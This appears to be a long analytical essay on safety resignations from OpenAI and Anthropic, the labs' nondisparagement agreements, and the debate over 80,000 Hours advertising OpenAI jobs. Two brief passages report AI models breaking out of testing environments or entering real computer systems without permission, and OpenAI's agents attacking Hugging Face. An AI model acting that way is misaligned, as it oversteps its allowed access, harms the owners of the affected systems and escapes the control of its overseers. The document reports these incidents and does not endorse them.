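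The board crisis can also support this view. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and Brundage was among the first to sign. Staff at any lab with a successful chief executive and valuable equity might do the same. That would also weaken Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has formal power over the company's board, as OpenAI's nonprofit directors had over Altman.

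Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, said that profit-maximising companies would of course maximise profit. A LessWrong commenter found this funny because, legally, Conjecture is a for-profit company and OpenAI wasn't. The commenter's point was that a company's legal status is weak evidence of the pressures on it.

### Why the events of 2024 fit both explanations

Evidence about OpenAI alone cannot settle this argument for either side, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that before May 2024 someone saw a 40% chance that shared incentives lead every frontier lab to neglect safety, and a 30% chance that OpenAI neglects it because of its own leaders while the other labs do not. They put the remaining 30% on neither being true, in which case any trouble would come from ordinary turnover and careless paperwork.

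Suppose also that the chance of something like the events of 2024 was 60% if shared incentives were at work, 60% if OpenAI's leaders were the problem, and 10% if neither was true.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of the events | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incentives | 40% | 60% | 0.24 | 53% |
| OpenAI only | 30% | 60% | 0.18 | 40% |
| Neither | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 7% |

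The last column divides each product by the products' total, 0.45. Shared incentives and OpenAI only both become more probable, while "neither" becomes less so. The odds between the first two remain 4 to 3 in favor of shared incentives, because the events were equally likely under both. Someone who felt vindicated in May 2024 was right to be more confident that something was wrong, but had no new reason to think the rival explanation was mistaken.

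A reader could reasonably dispute the two equal figures. A threat to vested equity is unusual, so an unusual chief executive may make one more likely. Raising the figure for the OpenAI-only explanation from 60% to 80% would make the two explanations equally likely, at 47% each.

Evidence from another lab can shift the odds much more. If a rival then did something that had a 60% chance under shared incentives and a 20% chance if the fault was OpenAI's alone, the odds in favour of shared incentives would rise from 4:3 to 4:1.

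### Where the people who left OpenAI went

Within two weeks of resigning, Jan Leike, one of the people who knew OpenAI best, joined Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". Lazzaro thought the new role sounded almost identical to the old one. Leike evidently thought a frontier lab other than OpenAI was a good place for this work.

John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. Fortune (2025) reported the next February that he had left Anthropic for Murati's new company. Pavel Izmailov, one of the two researchers OpenAI fired over an alleged leak, removed a mention of Elon Musk's xAI from his online profiles and listed Anthropic as his next job, according to LessWrong users.

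Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. One member of the EA Forum asked whether this was part of "a disturbing pattern" in which an unhappy engineer leaves an AI company, starts a supposedly safer one, and ends up running another competitor in the race. Another didn't see why anyone should believe his promise to resist commercial pressure, since he had helped to legitimise Altman's return. Someone replied that the pressure on him then had been more social than commercial. Another commenter wanted his cofounders, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, to say whether they objected only to short-term commercial pressure and still meant to profit immensely from AGI.

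The forum's discussion of Leike's move was more practical. The person who shared the news defended the post by saying that many EAs were deciding which big lab to join. A commenter who disliked seeing posts copied from Twitter still said they would welcome analysis of what the move meant for that decision.

Other people left the labs altogether. Cullen O'Keefe became director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, a nonprofit, and Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. People who had left OpenAI earlier were already working at the UK's AI Safety Institute and at METR.

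These choices are weaker evidence than they look. Leike had worked at OpenAI but not yet at Anthropic, so his move is better evidence about OpenAI than about Anthropic. Researchers who study the most capable models also have few possible employers, and the labs pay well. The people who went into law or government may have lost faith in every lab, or they may have preferred that kind of work.

### Anthropic's nondisparagement agreements

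Weeks later, around the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that he was confident, from private information he couldn't share, that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign nondisparagement agreements and keep them secret. In plainer terms, he said, it had offered at least one person a significant financial incentive never to say anything bad about the company and never to mention that promise. He had not heard of Anthropic withholding vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

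Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied that the company had never tied these terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had recognised that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the agreement against people who raised safety concerns.

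McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka thought this was untrue, because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade it. Neel Nanda, in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, then confirmed that he had signed such an agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, and published its wording. It required both sides to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential, which seems clear. McCandlish replied that Anthropic was not claiming never to have offered a confidential nondisparagement agreement. Habryka still wanted him to say plainly that it had.

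Nanda, who by then worked at Google DeepMind, had signed the Right to Warn letter on 4 June. The letter asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism over AI risks, and he signed it while bound by an agreement that he was not allowed to mention.

His terms and Anthropic's statements make it possible to compare the two companies.

| | OpenAI, until May 2024 | Anthropic, until mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
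| Cost of refusing | Vested equity, or the chance to sell it | Severance pay, which the person had not yet earned |
| Who received the terms | Departing staff in general | Staff offered severance, and some staff outside the US |
| Who could not criticise | The employee, apart from a few mutual agreements | Both sides, in Nanda's agreement |
| Secrecy | Covered the agreement's existence | Covered the agreement's existence, in Nanda's case |
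| Legal advice | Staff resisted requests for more time | The company paid for Nanda's independent lawyer |
| After exposure | Released most former staff by memo | Let people disclose the terms, and released Nanda when he asked |

Nanda's clause covered any "disparaging or untrue remark", so it barred true criticism, as OpenAI's did. It allowed whistleblowing under British law and reports of crimes or regulatory breaches. Nanda received cash and had no equity to lose. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and hadn't seriously considered turning the agreement down. His lawyer negotiated other changes, but Nanda did not ask to remove the nondisparagement clause.

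It is unclear how many people signed, but there were probably at least two, since Nanda didn't think he was the person Habryka had in mind. A researcher who left in mid-2023 said Anthropic had never offered him such terms. A current employee checked his contract and found no such terms, but other commenters pointed out that OpenAI's staff hadn't seen their terms until they left.

The best defence of Anthropic came from a startup founder. A leading investor and a leading law firm had each given him a severance letter template, and both templates included nondisparagement and confidentiality clauses. He said companies want these clauses because people they dismiss may tell their side of the story in public, while the company cannot safely answer. An employee who refuses to sign gives up only a bonus of a few weeks' or months' salary. He also asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which estimated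 that 70% to 80% of startups use a nondisparagement clause. That estimate is poor evidence, but the templates show that Anthropic could have adopted the terms without anyone planning to silence its critics.

Others were less forgiving. Anthropic presents itself as a company that its employees can hold to account, so they expected it to notice the problem without help. One commenter said Anthropic should have disclosed the terms in May, when the news about OpenAI broke, rather than after Habryka drew attention to them. OpenAI had behaved similarly. Its chief strategy officer told staff in May that the company had caught its cancellation clause about a month earlier, but OpenAI said nothing publicly about the clause until the press reported it.

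Some more invented figures give a rough idea of how much this should change anyone's mind. The clauses are so common that Anthropic might have had an 85% chance of using them if all labs share the same faults, and a 75% chance if the faults are OpenAI's alone. Odds of 4 to 3 that the faults are shared would then rise to about 3 to 2. But Anthropic didn't threaten anyone's vested equity, and the chance that it wouldn't might be 70% if the faults are shared and 95% if they are OpenAI's alone. That lowers the odds to about 10 to 9. The disclosure showed that Anthropic had kept some former staff quiet, but the difference over equity slightly favours the view that OpenAI was unusual.

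Anthropic also gave its staff ways to object. One employee described an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. An outside company runs the platform, and former employees can still use it. Reports went to McCandlish, or to the board if the person reporting didn't trust him. At the time, the director handling reports to the board was Daniela Amodei, so a complaint about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have gone to his sister. When another user pointed this out, the employee said he would suggest adding a different director.

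In October 2024 Anthropic added a commitment to the same policy not to use nondisparagement clauses to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns or from revealing that such a clause exists. This is a much stronger protection than the right to report to an agency, because it covers what people say in public. But Anthropic can change its own policy, as it did in February 2026 when it withdrew a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

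### Resignations from other labs

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026. *The Safety Team Left the Building*, a blog post written in the voice of an Anthropic AI model, quoted his public letter about pressure "to set aside what matters most" and said he had left to study poetry. Sharma wrote that he had seen the difficulty of living by one's values in himself and in society as well as at Anthropic. He didn't accuse the company of breaking a particular promise in the letter, so it is much weaker evidence than Leike's complaint about compute.

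Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 bears more directly on the comparison, because he had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He was a mathematician who had spent three years at the two companies on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reported him as saying that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

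Coxon's description of Anthropic closely matches Kokotajlo's 2024 prediction that each lab would persuade itself that it ought to win. It also supports part of the case for limiting the lesson to OpenAI, because Coxon thought Anthropic's staff took the danger more seriously. But he didn't think this had led them to behave differently.

He had little to gain financially from saying so, since he left after four months and Anthropic's equity begins to vest after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. Four months is also a short time to judge a company. His account of Anthropic's conduct up to that point was favourable. He said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what it would do as the pressure grew.

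Several of Coxon's former colleagues supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that current models posed no such threat, and that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, called Coxon's thread "very worth reading".

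These replies are evidence about staff speech, because senior people at Anthropic contradicted the reassuring version of their company's position under their own names, which few people at OpenAI had done in 2024. A sceptic could answer that such candour does Anthropic little harm, since fear of AI is part of its public identity and staff can call the technology dangerous while still saying that Anthropic should be the one to build it. Whether staff can criticise a particular decision by Anthropic's leaders would be a harder test.

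There is less evidence about the other labs. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025, and wrote that DeepMind's leadership didn't support the kind of high-impact security and privacy research he valued. His complaint resembles Kokotajlo's about publishing at OpenAI, but Carlini, like Leike, thought another lab would be better. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. He spoke warmly of the company and blamed nobody.

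Resignations are a poor way to rank the labs, because a company that hires nobody who worries about catastrophe will never lose such a person in protest. Anthropic has hired many such people, so more of its staff would resign over safety than xAI's even if Anthropic were run more carefully.

Mint reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their models broke out of testing environments or got into real computer systems without permission. This is some evidence that the two labs' problems have shared causes, although similar methods could have led to the same kind of accident at both companies, whatever their attitudes to safety.

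### The bet on Anthropic

By 2026 the departures from OpenAI had helped create a different worry, that people concerned about AI depended too heavily on one company, Anthropic. *Have we already lost?*, a series of LessWrong posts from April 2026, asked whether AI catastrophe was already likely and beyond the safety community's control. It concluded that it was not, but the author had become more pessimistic, partly because so much had gone into Anthropic.

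The author estimated that in 2024 Anthropic employed more of the field's talent than any other organisation, but less than half, counting skilled people more heavily. By 2026 it clearly employed a majority. The author didn't think this was necessarily bad, because if the best hope is for a careful lab to get far enough ahead to spend time on safer methods, that lab needs the best people. But if Anthropic is wrong about an important question, or lets profit and status affect its thinking, most of the field could go wrong with it. The author was sad that the AI safety community "does not really have an independent existence outside of Anthropic".

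A commenter on *Have we already lost?* called this an exaggeration, since plenty of AI safety organisations are not Anthropic, and said that if the author meant too many of them were too friendly to the company, the post should have been written that way. Another thought the author might mean that organisations without close ties to Anthropic no longer had much influence, which seemed plausible to this commenter for technical research but false for policy, governance and public opinion. Someone else explained that technical work was different because small models don't show most of the worrying behaviour, and the big labs publish late or not at all, so an outsider may be rediscovering what a lab already knows.

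The concentration of safety researchers is a bigger problem if the labs share the same faults. If OpenAI was the exception, its safety researchers moved to a better employer and can now do more. But if incentives common to the labs caused its problems, the people most worried about AI have made the same bet again with more talent at stake, and fewer of them remain outside the labs to notice if it fails.

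A commenter on a critical post by Mikhail Samin took the harsher view that rationalists and EAs had supported OpenAI and "were fooled once", then supported Anthropic and were fooled again. Much of the evidence for the claim about Anthropic is disputed. Critics accuse Anthropic's leaders of quietly dropping safety commitments and lobbying against strong regulation. In a 2024 discussion, one critic said he had yet to hear of a proposed AI regulation that Anthropic supported. In the same discussion, Nanda said he expected Anthropic to push for more of the policies he favoured than any other lab would. Anthropic's endorsement in September 2025 of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, fits Nanda's expectation better than the critic's view.

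Nanda's view is useful because he gave it after Anthropic had released him from his agreement. He was broadly a fan of the company and would have considered going back. He had recommended jobs there to friends in safety and in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, but would have been much more hesitant about a job purely on capabilities. His main criticism was that Anthropic seemed too willing to push the frontier forward and had not explained its change of policy since its first Claude model. He also accepted that the company might turn out to have done more harm than good, which he said was true of almost any important actor in a complicated situation.

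*Have we already lost?* also counted Anthropic's success as a reason for hope. In 2024 many people doubted that the company could keep up with rivals that had far more computing power, so any plan that relied on a careful lab being in front looked weak. By 2026 Anthropic's best models were competitive with OpenAI's, and such plans had become more plausible. But Coxon thought that staying competitive would eventually force Anthropic to cut corners.

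One LessWrong commenter guessed that if a dollar spent by an average AI company does 100 units of harm, a dollar spent by Anthropic does about 75. The commenter thought superintelligent AI would be slightly less likely to kill everyone if Anthropic controlled it, but that the company was still making things worse by adding to the competition. The commenter also saw a substantial chance, though below 50%, that Anthropic was the most harmful lab, because its reputation for caution might persuade governments that they needn't regulate. These are one person's guesses, but they show that someone can believe OpenAI is worse than Anthropic and still think that moving from OpenAI to Anthropic was a mistake.

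## The dispute over advertising OpenAI jobs

The nonprofit 80,000 Hours runs a job board of vacancies that it thinks could help with problems such as the risk of an AI catastrophe. Some of those vacancies were at OpenAI, so during the 2024 arguments about the company, 80,000 Hours had to decide whether to keep advertising them.

### The advice before the scandal

80,000 Hours set out its early position in *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, published in June 2023. The organisation thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", but didn't feel able to say which of these labs people should join.

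They thought the main benefit of a lab job for people early in their careers was "career capital", meaning the skills, contacts and reputation that help someone do more good later. They advised readers who didn't feel very good about a lab to avoid some jobs there, including marketing, fundraising and work on training large models more efficiently. But they guessed that it was sometimes right for 80,000 Hours to recommend roles that could harmfully advance AI capabilities, and said they could easily change their minds.

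One reader wanted more advice on which lab to choose, because an engineer who takes a capabilities job to build skills also helps the company they join. A staff member thought these three labs took the danger more seriously than others, but had no confident view beyond that.

The job board had less room for caveats than a long article. In May 2023 Remmelt, the critic of safety research at the labs, emailed staff about listings that included an IT support engineer at OpenAI and a prompt engineer at Anthropic. The board described its vacancies as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. Remmelt guessed that more than half of those readers knew little about the labs' history. By his account, staff removed one listing after his email and another after he complained publicly in February 2024, but otherwise referred him to their articles.

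### Raemon's proposal

Raymond Arnold, who writes online as Raemon, had estimated a 40% chance that a complete withdrawal from OpenAI would come to look clearly right. On 3 July 2024 he asked 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to stop listing any OpenAI jobs, and gave four reasons, in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024).

1. OpenAI had broken its compute pledge and then disbanded the Superalignment team.
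2. Its secret nondisparagement agreements had made it hard for anyone outside to learn what was going on there.
3. Helen Toner had described Sam Altman misleading the board. Her account included the claim that he had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund.
4. Several former employees, some of them in private, had told him that the company's safety culture was not on track to handle AGI.

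The first two reasons rested on documents and several people's accounts, but nobody else could check the private conversations, which makes them harder to weigh. Raemon was also cautious about the public evidence. He wouldn't have bet that Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo wanted everyone else to leave OpenAI, and was only slightly inclined to think they would object to the listings as they stood.

He was still willing to trade with OpenAI, but not to give it free help. In a trade, each side gets something and can withhold its own contribution if the other misbehaves. A free advertisement gave OpenAI applicants and a better reputation without requiring anything in return. He chose 80,000 Hours because he thought its job board was the largest source of EA recruits.

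He again conceded that a few people with a concrete plan might do good at OpenAI, but only if they could also get along with its leaders and keep their own judgement under social pressure. He later suggested that only about one effective altruist in 200 was good enough at this for the question to be worth discussing, and he doubted that such people found their jobs through a job board.

He thought OpenAI could regain some standing, but only by making sacrifices that it would be very unlikely to make if it were still exploiting people's goodwill. An apology from Altman would not count for much. Neither would a new version of the Superalignment team, because he expected OpenAI to do the minimum needed to look good. He would reassess the company if Altman left, though he knew this was unlikely. He would also reconsider if Greg Brockman and other senior leaders showed that they understood what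 had gone wrong, held Altman accountable and explained what would make them change their plans for building larger models.

Ben Millwood, who broadly supported the existing listings, doubted that anybody at OpenAI would worry about a job board. Raemon agreed that the community had no real bargaining power. He set out the conditions partly in case he had misjudged how hostile the situation was, and partly to show people who disagreed with him that he was being fair. He didn't expect to change OpenAI, so his case for removing the jobs depended on their effect on readers.

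### What Barnes would still list

Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied the same day. He said OpenAI had shown "a significant level of manipulativeness" and that he no longer trusted it to put preventing a catastrophe first. But he saw the board as listing roles, not endorsing organisations. A listed job had to let someone work on one of the problems 80,000 Hours cared about, or gain the experience to do so later. He disagreed with the missions of some of the employers listed.

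After that spring's news, he had already narrowed the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, which made up a small percentage of the jobs the company advertised.

The case for the security jobs was that even a reckless company does not want its models to leak to competitors, and the world is also better off if they don't. A security engineer would therefore be working towards something OpenAI's leaders already wanted, whatever the state of its safety culture. Raemon weakly disagreed because he thought OpenAI should find its own security staff, but he called the position reasonable and did not pursue the disagreement.

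Safety research jobs were harder to judge because someone had to decide whether the work was what OpenAI said it was. Raemon pointed to an advertisement for an Alignment Science researcher. The duties included writing code for training models, running experiments and building interfaces for people who supplied data, and most of them would have suited a product team equally well. He thought there was a 60% chance that this was a capabilities job with some safety language attached. He also asked how 80,000 Hours would know if OpenAI was labelling unhelpful jobs as alignment.

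Barnes answered by looking at the teams.

- **Alignment Science.** He was glad for people to join, because the team's stated aim was to keep AI systems following human intent even when people could no longer supervise them directly.
- **Preparedness.** He thought this work was good too, because the team's task was to track and prepare for catastrophic risks from the most capable models.
- **Safety Systems.** Here it depended on the job. He wanted people to look for unknown kinds of harm and to share what they learned with the industry, but he saw a risk that safety work would blend into product work, and allowed that he might need to list fewer of these roles.

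He did not expect the descriptions to be "straightforward lies" but accepted that the teams might lack resources. He would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI rewrote its goal to put less weight on safety.

Raemon replied that the compute pledge had already shown how little OpenAI's written commitments could be relied on. He added that lying was only one possibility. OpenAI might be running experiments on current models that would really help it control later ones, it might wrongly believe it was doing so, or it might be using the word "alignment" for publicity. The job advertisement could be the same in all three cases, so he thought 80,000 Hours had to judge the work for itself.

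LessWrong commenters disagreed about what work safety researchers would end up doing at OpenAI. One said they would be shocked if OpenAI pushed an alignment researcher into capabilities work against their will. Another had heard that staff were under a lot of pressure to make their safety research useful for products, and could imagine a new recruit ending up on profitable content filters that did nothing about catastrophic risk.

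Waiting a year to see what a team publishes would expose some bad teams but do little to confirm good ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a real safety team has a 90% chance of publishing relevant research within a year, and a product team relabelled as a safety team has a 60% chance because current models give it plenty to write about. Someone who starts with Raemon's 60% suspicion that the work is relabelled would become about 86% sure of it if the team published nothing. If the team did publish, the suspicion would fall only to 50%.

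The Superalignment team would have passed this test, because it published research while short of compute. Barnes could answer that he had never made resources a condition, because he thought safety researchers could do important work even when they had lower priority than capabilities staff. His test could show whether the work was real, but it was a poor guide to whether the company would support it.

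### Whether a listing is an endorsement

Jeff Kaufman, who defended the 80,000 Hours job board, saw no contradiction in advertising a useful job at a harmful organisation. He thought a job should qualify if, on some plausible set of values and beliefs about the world, it was among the best opportunities for the right person. By that standard, 80,000 Hours could list a job without believing that everyone who took it would do good.

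Owen Cotton-Barratt doubted that disclaimers could easily stop readers from assuming that the organisation running the job board approved of OpenAI. Its whole purpose was to help people do good through their careers, and it did approve of many of the employers listed. He also thought that people who believe in their employer's mission can simply help carry it out, while those who join in spite of the mission have to stay on guard.

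He proposed two sections, one for employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and the other for any role that might do good, preferably not under the 80,000 Hours name. He said he would be surprised, and would think better of the existing board, if a survey found that fewer than 10% of its users took a listing as a partial endorsement. Nobody in the discussion had such a survey or figures for how many people the board had sent to OpenAI. Raemon was relying on his impression when he called the board the largest source of recruits.

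Another participant, Rebecca, made a narrower point that doesn't depend on what readers assume. She argued that recommending a role means judging that a newcomer who knows nothing of the company's internal politics can do the job well. If the company withholds the resources a researcher needs, the researcher may be unable to do even basic work and may not gain much useful experience. This is a good objection to listing roles without considering the employer, because the employer can determine whether someone in the role is able to do useful work.

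A LessWrong commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours would advertise an environmental manager's job at the oil company BP. The work might consist entirely of preventing and cleaning up spills, but it would also improve the reputation of a company whose main business did harm. Anyone who thinks the job is still worth doing should probably accept the OpenAI listings, while anyone who disagrees is objecting to recommending roles at harmful companies in general, and rewording the listings would not resolve that objection.

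### Who needs the board to find OpenAI

Elizabeth, a critic on the EA Forum, questioned whether people who could do useful safety work at OpenAI needed 80,000 Hours to tell them that it was hiring. OpenAI was the best-known AI company in the world, and she thought that anyone who learned of its safety jobs only from 80,000 Hours' job board was unlikely to contribute much. The listing could still sway people who were undecided, but mainly through 80,000 Hours' reputation. She thought a disclaimer might even make the job look better, since readers would assume there must be a good reason to list something so dangerous.

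Invented numbers can illustrate her argument. Suppose 1,000 people read the board and five of them, in line with Raemon's estimate, could do good at OpenAI. If four of the five would have found the job anyway, the listing adds one suitable applicant. If 2% of the other 995 also apply because of it, it adds about 20 unsuitable ones. OpenAI will reject most of them, but it selects for technical ability and has little reason to select for the independence that Raemon thought necessary.

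Kaufman eventually conceded much of this. He was not convinced that seeing an OpenAI safety job on the board would improve anyone's plans, and he did not object to dropping those jobs for that reason. He also thought that leaving them up did little harm, though he would change his mind if many readers were new to effective altruism and ignored disclaimers. Elizabeth made an exception for information security, because a good security specialist might never have thought of applying to OpenAI. The two were therefore closer to agreeing on what to list than their arguments suggest.

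They still disagreed about whether OpenAI's treatment of its staff should keep its jobs off the board. Elizabeth thought a job board should not list any role at a company that had used earned pay as leverage over its staff. Kaufman replied that some important jobs have serious drawbacks, such as a key government post with very low pay, and that new applicants now knew about OpenAI's conduct. She answered that low pay is clear from the start, while OpenAI had misled people about the terms of the job and could not be trusted to keep to any deal. Her point is strongest for equity, because new staff would be relying on similar promises from the same company.

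### How blunt a warning should be

Oliver Habryka wanted 80,000 Hours to recommend whatever jobs it honestly thought were best, even if the association was embarrassing, and to be much harsher about the employers. He compared the organisation to a rating agency, which fails at its main task if it cannot publish a bad rating. His example was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a celebrated effective altruist, and Habryka said people who trusted the movement's opinion of him had suffered enormous harm.

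Cotton-Barratt largely accepted the comparison but thought a public warning should be courteous. If an organisation is very blunt, readers who expect some politeness may think it means something worse than it does, and harsh language can turn small quarrels into large ones. He also worried that if 80,000 Hours told people to treat OpenAI as a hostile workplace, OpenAI might reasonably be suspicious of applicants who came from 80,000 Hours. Those applicants would then have to hide where they had heard about the job or arrive under suspicion.

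Habryka thought recruits should never hide it. He thought 80,000 Hours should give its honest opinion and accept any retaliation, and that keeping quiet to avoid trouble meant giving in to a threat. He also didn't think ordinary courtesy applied to a company that had threatened to destroy millions of dollars of its employees' wealth to keep them from speaking.

The two men then wrote sample warnings, which were more similar than one would expect from their argument about manners. Cotton-Barratt's first draft mentioned the concerns of former staff, the broken promise of resources and the pressure to sign exit agreements. Habryka found it a little evasive. In his own version, he held OpenAI responsible for substantial harm, compared working there to joining a large tobacco company in the hope of making it less harmful, and advised against almost every job outside safety and computer security.

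Cotton-Barratt kept the tobacco comparison in his rewrite but said only that working at OpenAI "may be" like that. He also wrote that helping OpenAI with its mission was not obviously good, and that thoughtful people disagreed about whether to pause AI or speed it up. He attributed the remaining difference to his uncertainty about the facts. Habryka disagreed with the new text but called it defensible. Rohin Shah noticed that the paragraph would apply equally well to Anthropic, and Cotton-Barratt confirmed that he wanted to keep the specific complaints about OpenAI alongside it.

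Habryka also objected to criticism of OpenAI that he thought was inaccurate. When Raemon cited the company's loosening of its rules on military use as another broken commitment, Habryka replied that OpenAI had never promised to avoid working with armed forces. He thought false charges like this would make it harder to hold OpenAI to the promises it had made. Raemon removed the passage.

### Calls for a boycott

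Some people wanted to put pressure on 80,000 Hours. On LessWrong, an organiser of AI safety groups considered no longer linking to its work, telling people not to trust its advice, and urging other organisers to do the same until its job board carried warning labels. The organiser said they had told 80,000 Hours before that readers took a listing as an endorsement.

Another commenter worried that the threat might push 80,000 Hours into protecting its image when it should be thinking aloud, but also felt that the community had been far too warm towards OpenAI. Someone else replied that if 80,000 Hours had done something that deserved a boycott, people should say so, however hard that made it for the organisation to respond.

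Two other proposals targeted the labs. Chris Leong suggested that AI safety societies at elite universities might make a joint public commitment, though he could not think of a demand that OpenAI could plausibly meet while Altman was in charge. Geoffrey Miller wanted effective altruists to stigmatise all work in the AI industry. He argued that a decade of trying to influence the labs from inside had failed, and that recommending even a few of their jobs made moral condemnation less convincing.

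Nobody reported that an organisation had adopted any of these measures. The threat against 80,000 Hours came with a modest demand, which the organisation partly met.

### What 80,000 Hours changed

On 5 July 2024, two days after Raemon's post, Barnes changed the note that appeared with each OpenAI job. He changed it again on 8 August.

| Version | Description of OpenAI | Status of its jobs | Warning |
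|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 July | A "leading" company | No mention of jobs that the board did not list | A link to "considerations", and a mention of news stories about OpenAI's safety work |
| 5 July | A "leading" company | 80,000 Hours recommends specific positions, and not necessarily others | A link to "considerations" |
| 8 August | A "frontier" company | 80,000 Hours posts specific opportunities, and does not necessarily recommend others | A link to "concerns about doing harm", and a mention of concerns about OpenAI's HR practices |

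Raemon had suggested "frontier" because "leading" sounded like praise. He had also wanted applicants to judge for themselves whether each role would do more good than harm, but the August note left this out. He called the result an improvement, though it was a small one, because readers can't tell from "HR practices" that OpenAI had threatened to cancel people's vested equity. The note linked to the Washington Post's report about staff who wanted to talk to regulators. Neel Nanda thought Kelsey Piper's report would have been a better choice because it covered the threat to equity, which he would warn a friend about.

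The format limited how effective a disclaimer could be, whatever its wording. On 24 July Linda Linsefors said she could not find the disclaimer, and that it should be obvious to someone skimming the page. Barnes kept the August text short so people would notice it and follow the links.

80,000 Hours also rewrote its guide. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, wrote that the organization decided to do this in May because the events of the previous year had made it more concerned about people working for these companies, and because it wanted to explain why it still thought some people should. It made this decision and narrowed its listings before Raemon's post, so OpenAI's conduct seems to have changed the policy more than the forum argument did. The argument mainly changed the wording of the notes.

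80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) still answers that "it's complicated", but it has become more cautious. It now says that some lab roles could do a lot of good, where it used to say many. It lists the risk of contributing to dangerous AI first among the disadvantages, as one participant in the July discussion had asked. It says the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up progress towards very powerful AI, and it advises against work whose main effect is to do that, though it allows exceptions.

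They also reject the excuse that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and the labs' high pay suggests a shortage of talent. They add that wanting to influence a lab's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason for joining. They cite OpenAI's exit agreements as an example of how companies can restrict people after they leave, and warn that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of hiring someone who still has a stake in a lab. Even so, they think lab experience is among the best available to many people who want to work on AI safety.

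In September 2026, the guide still listed the leading companies "as of summer 2024", and its last substantial update was in August 2024. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face and the company has dismissed three safety researchers. Applicants have to take these events into account themselves.

The listing policy has moved further from its 2023 position. 80,000 Hours began to concentrate on the risks of AGI in 2025, and Barnes has since said that the board does not post capabilities jobs at frontier companies. It also won't post a job it thinks does net harm, even in the hope that a reader would do less harm in it than someone else would. He considered that "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger".

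Miller objected that this still assumes people can find a way to control AI much smarter than themselves. If they can't, he argued, all safety research at the labs is safety-washing, including the work Barnes considers real. That objection would rule out Anthropic's safety jobs as well as OpenAI's. Barnes asked him which of the listed jobs he thought were really capabilities work, and invited readers to report any that seemed to be about safety in name only.
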